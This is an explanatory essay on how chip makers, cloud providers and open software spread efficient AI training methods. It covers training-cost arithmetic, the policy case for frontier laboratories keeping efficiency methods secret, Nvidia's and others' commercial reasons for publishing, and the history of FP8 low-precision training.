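# How chip makers, cloud providers and open software spread efficient AI training methods

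## What makes training cheaper, and why secrecy about it is proposed

Training an AI model means running large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, and developers buy or rent specialised chips to do it. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen steeply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

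Some of the savings in AI training come from frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others come from firms whose customers train models: chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud providers that rent out chips by the hour, and the companies behind free training software such as PyTorch. These suppliers publish many of their methods and package them for anyone to use. One proposal in AI policy is that frontier laboratories should keep their own efficiency methods secret so that powerful and possibly dangerous AI spreads more slowly. Such secrecy would not stop the suppliers from publishing, so how well it could work depends on which savings the laboratories control.

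### The cost of a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a rule of thumb for language models: training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, a short piece of text. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out a small part of the work. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a fuller count gives 4.06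 × 10²⁵.

How long this takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Training runs fall well short of the peak. The share of it that a run achieves is the run's utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for language models. Rearranging their formula for training compute gives the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and the rental price turns chip-hours into money:

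chip-hours = operations needed ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 35% utilisation, takes about 8.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 gives 2.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $4.8 million. It would take about seven weeks on 2,048 chips, the number that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

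If the developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the chip's peak speed roughly doubles. The rest of the system does not speed up to match, so the arithmetic units spend more time waiting, and utilisation might fall to 25%. The run would then take about 1.7 million chip-hours and cost $3.3 million, a saving of 30% rather than half. The switch would be worth making at any utilisation above 17.5%.

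The table sets this change beside two others. The numbers are round and only illustrative.

| Change | Operations needed | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 35% | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Narrower number format | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 25% | 1.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Less waiting, same format | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 50% | 1.7 million | $3.3 million |
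| Half the operations | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 35% | 1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Half the operations, narrower format, utilisation back at 35% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 0.6 million | $1.2 million |

Because the terms multiply, modest gains from different places add up to a large one. The last row costs a quarter of the first.

All of these figures are for a single successful run, which is a small part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final run of V3 and said this excluded earlier research and experiments; analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). But the identity also holds for each experiment, so a method that makes the final run cheaper usually makes the earlier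 research cheaper too.

### Fewer operations, faster operations, less idle time

An efficiency method is any technique that lowers the cost of training a model to a given performance. It can act on three terms in that cost besides the hourly price, which depends more on markets than on method.

Developers can reduce the number of operations with a better architecture (the layout of the network), better training data, or a better optimiser (the rule that decides how far to move each parameter at each step). In one such architecture, the mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so most of the parameters are unused for any one token and don't count as active. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that this design reduces the compute needed about twofold, improved datasets about threefold, and better ways of cutting text into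 tokens about 1.6-fold. Two other changes had larger effects in the same analysis. At the compute levels of 2023, the move from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a correction to how developers divided their compute between larger models and more data. The gain also depends on the size of the training run. For very small runs, of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold saving in compute, which is less than the saving from hardware over the same time.

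Chip makers can make each operation faster or cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years for machine learning chips, and a further gain of up to tenfold from narrower number formats.

The remaining factor is idle time. A chip waits when data cannot reach its arithmetic units fast enough, when one calculation needs the result of another, and when it needs results from other chips. Spreading a run over more chips tends to increase the waiting. Engineers reduce it with parallelism, the scheme for dividing a model and its data among chips, and with kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. Raising a run's utilisation from 20% to 60% cuts its cost by two thirds, with the same chips and the same resulting model.

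The ways of cutting training costs interfere with one another. A narrower number format raises a chip's peak speed but lowers utilisation, as in the example, and if it makes the arithmetic too imprecise, the model may need more training to reach the same quality. A mixture-of-experts model needs fewer operations but more communication between chips. The actual saving can therefore be much smaller than the calculated one, and much of the engineering that suppliers share is meant to prevent this.

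### What the published estimates leave out

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress measure only reductions in the number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, identifies models that match earlier capabilities with less training compute than any previous model, and converts the difference into a yearly reduction. Compute here means the number of operations, so kernels that raise utilisation from 35% to 50% cut the training bill by 30% without changing the count. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit multiplication doesn't change it either, because each multiplication counts as one operation.

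Number formats are counted in a different series, which tracks hardware. But that series usually measures a chip's rated speed per dollar, which ignores idle time, so both series are likely to miss gains in utilisation. This makes it hard to tell how much suppliers matter, since formats, kernels and parallel training libraries are much of what they give away. Software that makes mixture-of-experts models practical to train is still counted indirectly, through the models that developers build with it.

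*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that earlier work relied on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, and that these do not directly measure what any particular innovation contributed. An estimate of a threefold gain per year therefore does not show how much of the gain came from methods a laboratory could have kept secret.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

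Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of the consequences. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy a compute budget *b* of so many operations, and the budget yields a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), and so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h stands for hardware price performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency, and both improve over time. The model has no separate term for utilisation, but f_h can include it if one counts the operations a dollar actually buys. In the worked example, a dollar buys 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations at the start and 9 × 10¹⁷ after the change of format.

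An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget, whatever its size, achieves higher performance. Pilz and colleagues trace both effects through three kinds of actor: large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier; secondary actors, who invest a good deal without trying to lead; and compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals. Suppose some "Capability X" appears once performance passes a fixed level. Large investors reach that level first. Further efficiency gains allow secondary actors, and eventually compute-limited actors, to reach it too. By then the large investors have achieved higher performance, unless performance has hit a ceiling beyond which improvement is no longer useful, in which case the others catch up.

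The large investors in this model are mainly the frontier laboratories. A compute-poor developer has a far smaller budget for chips. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the term means having roughly a tenth as much compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. The essay adds that if both sides gain equally from a trick, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. This performance effect is reassuring to a laboratory that wants to stay ahead, but it does not keep Capability X scarce. If X is dangerous, the absolute cost of reaching it is what matters, and the access effect lowers that cost whoever is in the lead.

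The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, an assumption they later drop. Laboratories have come to publish less, partly for competitive reasons and partly for fear of misuse. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Advances therefore accumulate inside the laboratories, and others obtain them only through leaks, parallel invention, or employees who change jobs. In the peer-reviewed version of 2025, Pilz and colleagues still conclude that proprietary advances widen the leaders' advantage.

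### The argument for keeping methods secret

Laboratories would keep their algorithmic insights secret. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. This definition follows Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and it excludes a trained model's weights (its parameters) and knowledge that is already public. An insight may be an efficiency method or may improve a model in some other way, for instance after training.

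The argument for secrecy starts from the access effect. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first at the frontier laboratories. Cost keeps everyone else out for a while, and each efficiency method that becomes public lowers that cost. Keeping a method secret therefore keeps a dangerous capability expensive for longer. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce with a certain method and $400 million without it, and all other progress halves both figures every year. An actor with $50 million can afford it after one year if the method is public and after three if it is secret. Secrecy in this case delays the actor by two years, but does not stop the spread permanently. Governments and laboratories could use the time to find out what the capability can do, patch vulnerable software, or tighten controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis.

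*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) similarly argues that export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring a capability and so delay it for a limited time, best spent on defences further downstream. Secrecy about methods also raises this cost, and laboratories already have a commercial reason to practise it. The history of the operations term gives secrecy some support, because if a couple of insights account for most of the gain, withholding the next one of that size could matter a great deal. However, researchers published both of the big insights, so the record does not show what would have happened if they had been kept secret. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* makes a more combative case for secrecy, treating "key algorithmic secrets" as a prize that China could steal, on a par with the weights of finished models.

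The usual objections to secrecy are that methods leak and that others rediscover them. Toner (2026), in testimony to the United States Senate, said that American companies' algorithmic secrets are exposed to hackers and insiders, but also that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to attribute their progress to theft alone. According to Epoch AI, several other developers released reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. If someone rediscovers the method in the example and publishes it after eighteen months, the two years shrink to six months, and if that happens within the first year, secrecy gains no time. However, a leak does not give everyone the capability, because a method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

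Leaks, rediscovery and job moves erode a laboratory's secret, but suppliers can make training cheaper even while the secret holds. A chip maker that publishes a faster number format, or a software company that releases a better parallel training library, wants as many customers as possible to adopt it. In the worked example, the drop from $4.8 million to $3.3 million required nothing from a frontier laboratory. To take invented rates, if free methods from suppliers made costs fall fourfold each year instead of twofold, the actor with $50 million would have the capability after a year and a half rather than three years, and the secret would have delayed that actor by one year instead of two. The real rates depend on how much of the remaining saving lies in operations, where laboratories have the most to hide, and how much lies in speed and idle time, where suppliers do much of the work and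 have reasons to share it.

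## Why chip makers and platform companies give methods away

A chip maker that publishes a faster training method gives its customers a way to buy fewer chips. The usual explanation for publishing anyway is that methods and chips are complements, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, as cheaper flights raise demand for hotel rooms. But unlike cheaper flights, which don't change how many rooms each traveller needs, a better training method reduces the number of chips each run needs, so the explanation works only if customers respond to cheaper training by doing a lot more of it.

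### When a cheaper method sells more chips

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a method halves the number of chips needed for each unit of training, and chips are the only cost. The price of training halves, so customers buy 2^e times as much of it. Each unit takes half as many chips, so total chip sales change by a factor of

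2^e × ½ = 2^(e−1)

This comes to 1.41 at an elasticity of 1.5 and to 0.81 at an elasticity of 0.7. At exactly 1, sales stay level.

But developers also pay for staff and data, and a method that saves chips does not make these cheaper. If chips account for half of the total cost, halving the number needed lowers the price of training by only a quarter. Chip sales are then multiplied by ½ × (4/3)^e, so they rise only if the elasticity e exceeds 2.4. The table gives all amounts as multiples of their level before the method appeared.

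| Elasticity | Training bought, if chips are the only cost | Chip sales, if chips are the only cost | Chip sales, if chips are half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 1.03 |

The formula holds the price of a chip fixed, but a seller with market power can change that price. Suppose the method works only on a new chip. The seller can charge twice as much for that chip because it does twice the work. Training then costs customers the same as before, so they buy the same amount of it, using half as many chips. The seller's revenue does not change, but its manufacturing costs halve. At the 71.1% gross margin Nvidia reported for its fiscal year 2026, gross profit would rise by about a fifth. A method that also runs on chips customers already own is worth much less to the seller, because those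 customers get the extra capacity for free and can put off buying more chips.

A seller can also gain at its rivals' expense. A chip maker with 60% of the market might publish a method that works only on its chips. If the elasticity is 0.7 and every customer switches to its chips, the market shrinks to 81% of its former size, but the company has all of it and its sales rise by 35%. A company that already had more than 81% of the market would lose sales. This reason to publish is therefore stronger for a challenger than for a dominant firm, which has more to gain from keeping its existing customers.

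### How buyers have responded so far

The nearest estimates of the elasticity come from the market for running finished models, where customers pay by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same model at different prices, and the paper's preferred estimate, which uses day-to-day changes in those prices, puts the elasticity just above one. Demirer and colleagues call this preliminary because prices may themselves react to demand, and they could not fully remove that effect. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a newsletter post by whoisnnamdi, also analyzes OpenRouter's sales and finds an elasticity of almost exactly one.

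These estimates could be too high or too low for chips. When one seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other sellers and add nothing to total demand, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower. But a day-to-day estimate for a single model leaves out customers who find new uses over the following year, or who spend what they save on a better model. Many customers do seem to switch to better models. The price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, while the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed.

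The long history of computing suggests that demand responds more strongly to falling prices. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, after inflation. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, after which the share stopped rising. An elasticity above one would make spending rise as prices fell, but new uses for computers would also have raised spending.

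In January 2025, DeepSeek released a new model that it seemed to have trained cheaply. Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86% on 27 January, erasing $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributed the fall to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. In the terms of the example, investors feared a low elasticity. They may also have feared competition, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* gives as the trigger. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's model as an "excellent AI advancement".

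The fall came one day after Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended, so the next annual accounts cover almost exactly the year that followed. Revenue rose 65% that year, from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, it was $96.2 billion, up 106% on a year earlier. Cheaper training clearly did not make demand for chips collapse. The growth in sales doesn't show that the elasticity is above one, though, because demand was growing for other reasons. If those reasons alone had tripled sales, and cheaper training had then cut them by 19% at an elasticity of 0.7, sales would still have grown 2.4-fold.

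The accounts also mix training with other uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes in the company's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) that running finished models has overtaken training as the main use of its systems. Nvidia also helps finance some of the demand. It invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, and its investments include developers that buy its chips. All of this evidence is consistent with an elasticity of around one in the short run, and perhaps higher over several years, but none of it measures demand for training directly.

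### Selling the next chip

Nvidia's account leaves little doubt that it expects demand to respond strongly. Huang's review says open models, whose parameters anyone may download, will "activate demand across the entire stack", from applications down to chips and energy. In *Business*, the opening part of its annual filing to the US securities regulator, Nvidia says it has sped up releases of open models "in support of market development". What a company tells investors about its strategy is partly advertising. But a regulator reads the filing, and Nvidia seems to have little reason to invent a commercial motive for something it could present as generosity.

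Nvidia also warns in the filing, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers run it on competitors' platforms. The company therefore has a reason to give away methods and models in a form that runs best on its own chips.

Nvidia gives away methods at every level of the training software. Megatron-LM, a library for dividing a model among many chips, is free, and so is Transformer Engine, which handles training in low-precision number formats on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has also published much of what another developer would need to build models similar to its open Nemotron family. Nvidia (2025) launched the third generation in December 2025 with datasets and environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Its developer page offers over 10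 trillion tokens of data, training recipes, and technical reports that explain how to recreate the models. On the same page, Nvidia advertises easy deployment on its own chips, "any NVIDIA GPUs".

The recipes also lead developers towards other Nvidia products. The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into* describes how Nvidia released training pipelines for one model in the family, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, that run on its own Megatron-Bridge software, along with reinforcement learning recipes for its NeMo-RL library. A developer can rewrite a recipe for another maker's chips, but following it as published is less work. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI* likewise interprets the free models as a bet on demand for the hardware and software they run on.

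In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia lists $29 billion of future commitments for cloud services to support research on its open models and on its software for self-driving vehicles. It doesn't say how much is for each.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which eight AI companies contribute data, evaluations and expertise to an open model (Nvidia, 2026). They include Mistral AI, which trains large models of its own, Black Forest Labs, which works on images and video, and LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents. Mistral and Nvidia are to develop the first base model together, train it on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, and release it as the foundation for the next generation, Nemotron 4. In the announcement, Nvidia refers to transparency, sovereignty and more efficient model development. The companies also have practical reasons to join, since none of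 them has to pay for the whole of a large training run. Nvidia gets a model shaped by the needs of firms that are likely to buy chips. Huang's review lists four of the eight (Cursor, Perplexity, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab) among the model builders that recently became Nvidia customers. It is unclear whether the coalition won their business, because the review does not give the order of events.

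### Keeping developers on one platform

Developers who learn one vendor's tools and write their code around them find it hard to switch to another. Nvidia's main such tool is CUDA, the programming system for its chips, which it introduced in 2006. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes a cycle in which CUDA attracts developers, developers create new algorithms, the algorithms open up markets, and a larger base of installed chips attracts more developers. He calls the resulting confidence "one of the deepest moats we have created". According to its annual filing, Nvidia has over 7.5 million developers using CUDA and its other tools, and more than half of its engineers work on software. It also runs courses and has partnerships with hundreds of universities, so many students come across its tools before they choose a chip.

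Published methods reinforce this cycle because when a researcher releases a new technique as CUDA code, owners of other chips must wait until someone translates it. Nvidia can therefore benefit from methods it did not write, as long as they were written for its platform.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, where many of these people share their work. The site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets for over 18 million users. Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). That price would be hard to justify for Hugging Face's present business, but it is fairly cheap as a way of selling chips. At Nvidia's fiscal 2026 margin, about $18 billion of extra sales, spread over any number of years, would cover it, ignoring interest. Nvidia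 sold twelve times that amount in fiscal 2026. Morningstar's *Nvidia* likewise treats the deal as immaterial to Nvidia's finances and sees its value in the company's standing among open-source developers.

Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to all chips and clouds, and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. The promise is compatible with Nvidia's commercial motive. People who download an open model must run it somewhere, usually on Nvidia's chips, as Fortune's *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (2026) points out. Nvidia therefore profits when the whole platform grows, and it could lose developers by giving its own products an advantage there. Nvidia's largest rivals also had a stake in a neutral Hugging Face, since AMD, Intel and Qualcomm backed its latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging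 Face* (2026).

Owning Hugging Face would help Nvidia even if it didn't favor its own products on the platform. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia would see which models are gaining users and which datasets customers download. A chip designer could use this information to decide which operations its next product should speed up. In early September, the purchase still had to clear regulatory hurdles, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*.

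### Free products as a weapon, and as a standard

Giving something away also makes it harder for others to charge for it, and Nvidia has some reason to want this for models. If a few laboratories controlled all the good models, they would be powerful buyers of chips, and several large technology companies already design their own chips. Nvidia's sales are already concentrated. Five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money it was owed in July 2026, although direct customers include server makers and cloud providers that sell on to others. Good free models allow thousands of smaller firms that could not design a chip to build AI products. This motive is an inference. In his review, Huang praises the frontier laboratories' services and says Nvidia uses them.

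The effect on the laboratories' prices also seems modest so far. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with equal benchmark scores, yet in late 2025 open models supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter.

Microsoft, Meta, Google and AMD also give away training software, and their motives have to be inferred largely from how they make money. Microsoft released DeepSpeed, which, like Megatron-LM, spreads a training run over many chips. The company sells computing time through its Azure cloud, so it benefits when customers can manage larger runs.

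Meta created PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers now write their models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so the complement explanation fits it badly, but it benefits from a common standard in other ways. Outsiders find bugs and add features at no cost to Meta, and new employees arrive knowing the tools. Every chip maker has to support PyTorch to be taken seriously, which helps Meta make suppliers compete for its enormous chip orders. A free framework also prevents a competitor from owning the software on which Meta's research depends.

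Google's JAX is a rival framework that runs on several makers' chips, including Google's own TPU. Few outside developers would learn to program a TPU if they had to buy the software first. A developer can learn JAX on an Nvidia chip and rent TPUs later.

AMD, Nvidia's main challenger in this kind of chip, has to win over developers who are used to CUDA. It publishes most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, as open source, and includes tools for converting CUDA programs. Charging for this software would make it harder to persuade customers that switching is easy. Competition between chip makers therefore spreads methods twice, first when one company publishes a method to attract customers and again when its rivals adapt it to their own chips.

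### What suppliers keep closed

The same companies are selective about what they release. Nvidia distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN, two of its central libraries of neural network kernels, in compiled form without most of their source code. CUDA's licence forbids users to reverse engineer its output to run it on other makers' chips. To run on a TPU, JAX needs a component that Google supplies only in compiled form. Chip makers also decide who may work with a new chip before it goes on sale, so their own engineers and chosen partners can have optimised software ready when everyone else is just starting.

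Nvidia also sells some of its software. Customers pay for licences to AI Enterprise, a suite that includes some tools from the NeMo family. Other parts of NeMo are free. Even Nemotron is less open than some of the marketing suggests. Nvidia's developer page calls the models' training data open, but the company released only parts of the data for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, according to The Decoder. Nvidia offers that model under its own licence, which permits commercial use.

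Most of these restrictions protect suppliers against other suppliers and do little to stop customers from training cheaply. Anyone with a suitable Nvidia chip can download cuDNN and get its full speed without seeing the source code. Frontier laboratories keep methods secret to stop others from using them, whereas Nvidia lets others use its closed code, but only on its own chips. Closed code at a chip maker therefore does little to slow the spread of AI, except where developers cannot get the chips.

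### Commercial interest or scientific habit

If suppliers choose what to release based on commercial interest, they should first publish whatever makes their next product attractive. As the pricing example shows, the seller gains most from a method that needs a new chip. Software for a new number format, for instance, should appear at about the same time as the first chip that supports it. Methods that mainly help old chips, or that work equally well on a competitor's chips, should come later or from someone else.

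Nemotron gives the prediction some support. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*, Nvidia claims that NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, increases the throughput of the largest Nemotron 3 model fivefold on its Blackwell chips. But Nvidia also released Nano Omni in older formats, and Huang's review says that improvements to Nvidia's libraries benefit every generation of chips in use. Support for older chips also fits the commercial account, though less neatly, because customers may pay more for a chip that will get faster after they buy it. An account that fit every kind of release would predict nothing, so the order and timing of releases matter.

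A simpler explanation for much of the publishing is that researchers want to publish. They are trained to do it, other researchers judge them by their papers, and a good publication record helps them find their next job. Companies that forbid it have trouble hiring. On this view, Nvidia and Meta publish methods for roughly the same reasons as a university, and executives talk about market development to justify the expense to shareholders.

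Scientific norms and commercial interest predict different behavior when publishing a method would help science but not sales. Scientific norms would lead researchers to publish a method that runs as well on AMD's chips as on Nvidia's, and to do so when the results were ready or a conference deadline arrived. Commercial interest would lead a company to delay or withhold such a method and to time other releases to product launches. Researchers also get more academic credit for papers than for maintaining a library for years, fixing other people's bugs and adapting it to each new chip, so a company that pays for this work probably expects sales from it. Companies probably also expect sales from cloud commitments worth billions of dollars, since researchers don't have the authority to sign them.

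Frontier laboratories hire from the same universities as the chip makers, and their researchers presumably share the same norms. But these laboratories sell access to models, and they have come to publish much less about how they train them. This suggests that many researchers want to publish out of habit, but employers allow it or not depending on their business. The comparison is imperfect, because people who care most about publishing may avoid secretive employers, and the laboratories also cite the risk of misuse as a reason to publish less.

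## Low-precision arithmetic, from chip design to default setting

Over about a decade, developers have moved most of the arithmetic in AI training from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones, and some now train with 4 bits. Narrower number formats are more closely tied to a product than any other method that suppliers give away, because they reach full speed only on chips with circuits built for them. A new format also needs kernels, a recipe that keeps training stable, and a large training run to persuade cautious customers. Nvidia supplied most of these for its own formats, but important parts came from DeepSeek and universities.

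### What fewer bits save, and what they lose

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa that gives its digits. A name such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus a sign bit. Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, while extra mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers smaller.

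| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4, E2M1 version | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

A chip multiplies two mantissas roughly as people do long multiplication, digit by digit, so the size of the circuit grows with the square of the mantissa's length. Counting the leading 1 that these formats don't store, BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64 single-bit products, E4M3 needs 16 and E2M1 needs 4. A chip can fit more of the smaller multipliers, but it still has to add up the products in a wide format. The circuits for that don't shrink, so speed increases by less than the multipliers shrink. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025)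 gives the rated speeds for Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. Multiplication in 8 bits runs twice as fast as in BF16. In 4 bits it runs four times as fast as in BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300, both Blackwell products.

Narrow numbers also take up less memory and take less time to move. The parameters of a 50-billion-parameter model fill 100 gigabytes in BF16 and 50 in an 8-bit format. The savings during training are smaller because developers usually keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32. Each training step changes a parameter only slightly, and rounding in a narrow format would erase the change. The next E4M3 number above 1 is 1.125, so a parameter stored as 1 would have to grow by more than 0.06 in a single step for its stored value to change.

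*FP8-LM* (2023), which describes an early framework for 8-bit training, identifies reduced range and precision as the two main obstacles. E4M3 cannot hold anything above 448, and it rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero. Many of the gradients used to update the parameters are much smaller than that. Software therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a scaling factor before converting it, so that its largest entry is near the top of the range, and undoes the scaling after the matrix multiplication.

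Scaling works badly when a matrix contains outliers, a few entries far larger than the rest. Suppose the largest entry is 1,000 and most others are near 0.002. Scaling 1,000 down to 448 also shrinks the others to about 0.0009, which E4M3 rounds to zero. Language models regularly produce such outliers, and much of the work on low-precision training deals with them.

### FP8 and the proof from DeepSeek

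Nvidia announced the H100 on 22 March 2022, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts next-generation H100 GPUs, its most powerful chips yet* (2022) listed a "Transformer Engine" among its new features. The engine combines circuits for 8-bit floating-point (FP8) multiplication with software that, according to Nvidia, automatically chooses between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic and rescales the numbers in each layer. Nvidia claimed up to nine times faster training than on its previous chip, the A100, though FP8 alone could explain only a small part of that speedup.

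The paper that defined the format came out in September 2022, half a year after the chip that used it. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), who worked at Nvidia, Arm and Intel, proposed FP8 as a common format for exchanging data between different makers' hardware. They recommended E4M3 for parameters and for activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, and E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. They followed the usual conventions for floating-point numbers except where breaking them clearly helped. For example, E4M3 has no code for infinity, and the codes this frees raise its largest number from 240 to 448.

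Micikevicius and colleagues trained image classifiers, translation models and language models of up to 175 billion parameters in simulated FP8, with the same settings as for 16-bit training. The software rounded each number to the nearest FP8 value and then multiplied in a wider format, which tests accuracy but saves no time. The results fell within the normal variation between runs for all but one small image classifier. The largest model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 6.68 with FP8 and 6.65 with BF16. Both figures are from three quarters of the way through training, because the BF16 run had not finished.

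Other companies, including Tesla, had also proposed 8-bit formats. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) mentions that a working group at the IEEE, the engineering standards body, was preparing a common standard. It also describes the two leading proposals as so similar that choosing between them should matter little in practice. Methods developed for one FP8 chip were therefore likely to work on another with modest changes.

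DeepSeek gave the strongest public evidence for FP8 in December 2024, when it released V3. It had used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training, which ran on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for every 128 activations and every 128 × 128 block of parameters, rather than one for a whole matrix, so an outlier reduced the precision of only the numbers in its own group. Because the numbers within a small group tend to be closer in size, DeepSeek could use E4M3 even for gradients and keep the extra mantissa bit.

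DeepSeek also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total when it added up the thousands of products in an FP8 matrix multiplication. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the running total into full FP32 after every 128 products. This slowed some of the work, but the chip could do other multiplications in the meantime.

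Before training V3, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their losses, which measure prediction error during training, differed by less than 0.25%. Nobody trained V3 itself in BF16 for comparison, so the only evidence at full size is that training went smoothly and produced a good model. That was probably enough for developers choosing a format. By September 2025, Nvidia called 8-bit training "widely adopted".

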